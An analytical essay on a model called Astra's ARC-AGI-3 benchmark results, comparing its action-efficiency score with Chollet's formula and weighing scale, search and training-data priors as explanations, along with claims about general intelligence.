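With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had thought that AI systems might complete games but would need many more actions than people. It found instead that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

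ARC Prize was also struck by Astra's notes, which used a shorthand that Astra invented for each game. One short line might record the turn, the player's position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. This fits Hutter's view that understanding and compression are the same thing. But ARC Prize doesn't report whether shorter notes go with higher scores, and short notes are practical for any model that has to carry its memory forward in writing.

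### Chollet's formula and the ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's 2019 formula than the earlier benchmarks did, but several terms are missing.

| Term in the formula | Counterpart in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Scope | Games that people designed |
| Value of a task | Equal for every game |
| Skill threshold | Completing a level |
| Experience | Number of actions, compared with people |
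| Priors | None |
| Generalization difficulty | No number, though the hidden games differ from the public ones |

Action efficiency is only a rough substitute for learning efficiency, though *ARC Prize 2025* treats them as the same thing. Chollet's formula counts the relevant new information that a system receives, while the benchmark counts every action equally, whether it reveals the whole rule, reveals nothing, or just carries out a plan. Suppose someone who already knows a level can finish it in 40 moves, and two newcomers take 50 and 60. The second newcomer used twice as many extra moves to learn, but with a baseline of 50, the two score 100% and 69%, which makes their learning look more similar than it was. Conversely, if two players learn equally fast, the one who plans shorter routes scores higher.

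Astra's 51.7% advantage over people may therefore come partly from better planning. ARC Prize could check this, because it has estimated the fewest moves that someone who knows the game needs to complete each level. Subtracting this number from both Astra's move count and the human count would give a better measure of how many moves each used to learn the game.

In one respect the benchmark is more like Legg and Hutter's measure than Chollet's. It counts every action from the first, so careless exploration lowers an agent's score.

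The most important difference between ARC-AGI-3's score and Chollet's formula is that the score has no term for priors. A system that had learned nearly the whole solution from a million similar games would score close to zero by Chollet's formula, but it could get full marks on ARC-AGI-3 and would probably need fewer actions than a person. The ARC-AGI-3 score also doesn't penalize a model for anything it learned in pretraining. ARC Prize tries to keep relevant priors small by hiding the games and making them unusual, which is sensible, but nobody has measured whether it works.

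Computation doesn't lower the score either, because reasoning steps don't count as actions. ARC Prize reports cost separately, and its *Leaderboard* plots every score against it. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that comparisons with people reveal differences that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but objects to treating human-like efficiency as the standard for good reasoning. Two players can take the same number of actions and still understand the game differently.

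### Scale, search or priors

The simplest scaling explanation, that predicting more text with bigger networks is enough, fits these results poorly. ARC Prize reports that even in March 2026, the newest models performed poorly on the original 2019 puzzles if they answered without reasoning. Scores rose after developers trained models to reason. Supporters of scaling can point out, however, that all these systems are language models and that each generation did better.

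With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, which is hard to explain if reasoning deserves all the credit. With the Standard harness it scored 35.2%, twice its score at the "low" setting, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in the notes that the harness keeps. These scores suggest that much of Astra's ability is stored in the network and doesn't depend on a long search before each move. Even without private reasoning, though, Astra is not a pure text predictor, since it still writes notes and has presumably been trained to reason and act.

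Chollet argues that reasoning and search supplied what prediction lacked. The jump from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% supports him, though OpenAI's training on ARC tasks may explain part of the gain. If he is right, that is evidence against the idea that a good enough compressor is already intelligent. His explanation is still consistent with Legg and Hutter's theory, because their ideal agent, AIXI, combines a predictor with a planner. Adding search to a trained predictor roughly follows that design.

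The remaining explanation is that the scores come from priors that developers gave their systems. The evidence for this is quite good on the original puzzles, because OpenAI trained o3 on them and a small network can get a similar score from practice alone. For ARC-AGI-3, the explanation is mostly suspicion. The public games have been available since March, three of them as a preview since July 2025, and developers could have generated any number of similar ones. ARC Prize says that its official leaderboard will discount this kind of preparation "to the extent possible", but it can't inspect what OpenAI trained Astra on.

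Two things count against attributing Astra's result entirely to practice on similar games. OpenAI roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games without further training, so lack of practice was not the only reason for the low scores in the spring. And if Astra did practise on similar games, what it learned carried over to 55 hidden games that ARC Prize had deliberately made different. Some of what carried over may be a general strategy, such as trying each key once and recording what changes. Chollet's measure of intelligence discounts skill that comes from priors but exempts strategies for learning, so by his definition a model that acquired such a strategy in training would have become more intelligent. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train the same model with and without game-like data and test both versions, which no outside researcher can do with Astra.

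### Does anyone claim it is general intelligence?

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about that time, and perhaps to that model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, praised the model for solving new environments and for "how efficiently it learns to do so". But ARC Prize also writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Before any model did well on ARC-AGI-3, it had announced that solving the benchmark would not prove general intelligence. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike most of what people deal with. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI's own definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, which the games don't test.

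Chollet's position has moved since 2024. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated his remark that OpenAI had set back progress toward general intelligence by five to ten years, but he made that remark before o3 existed. *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" and expects agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. It also argues that these models reason well only on subjects that their training covered and whose answers can be checked exactly. People can reason about subjects they know little about, so the paper concludes that these models fall short of general intelligence.

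That was in the spring, when the best score was 0.50%. The ARC-AGI-3 games seem to be a counterexample, because ARC Prize built them to be unfamiliar and gave the models no way to check an idea except by playing. A defender of the spring view can answer that OpenAI may have trained on this kind of game, or that grid games with exact rules are still an easy case. In its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize makes neither argument. It calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and leaves the question of general intelligence to later benchmarks.

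ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement. These would be unusual subjects for the series because its earlier benchmarks all relied on tasks that ordinary people find easy, and most people would not find it easy to invent something new on demand. If ARC Prize can no longer find easy tasks that the best models fail, the criterion Chollet proposed in 2024 will be close to being met.
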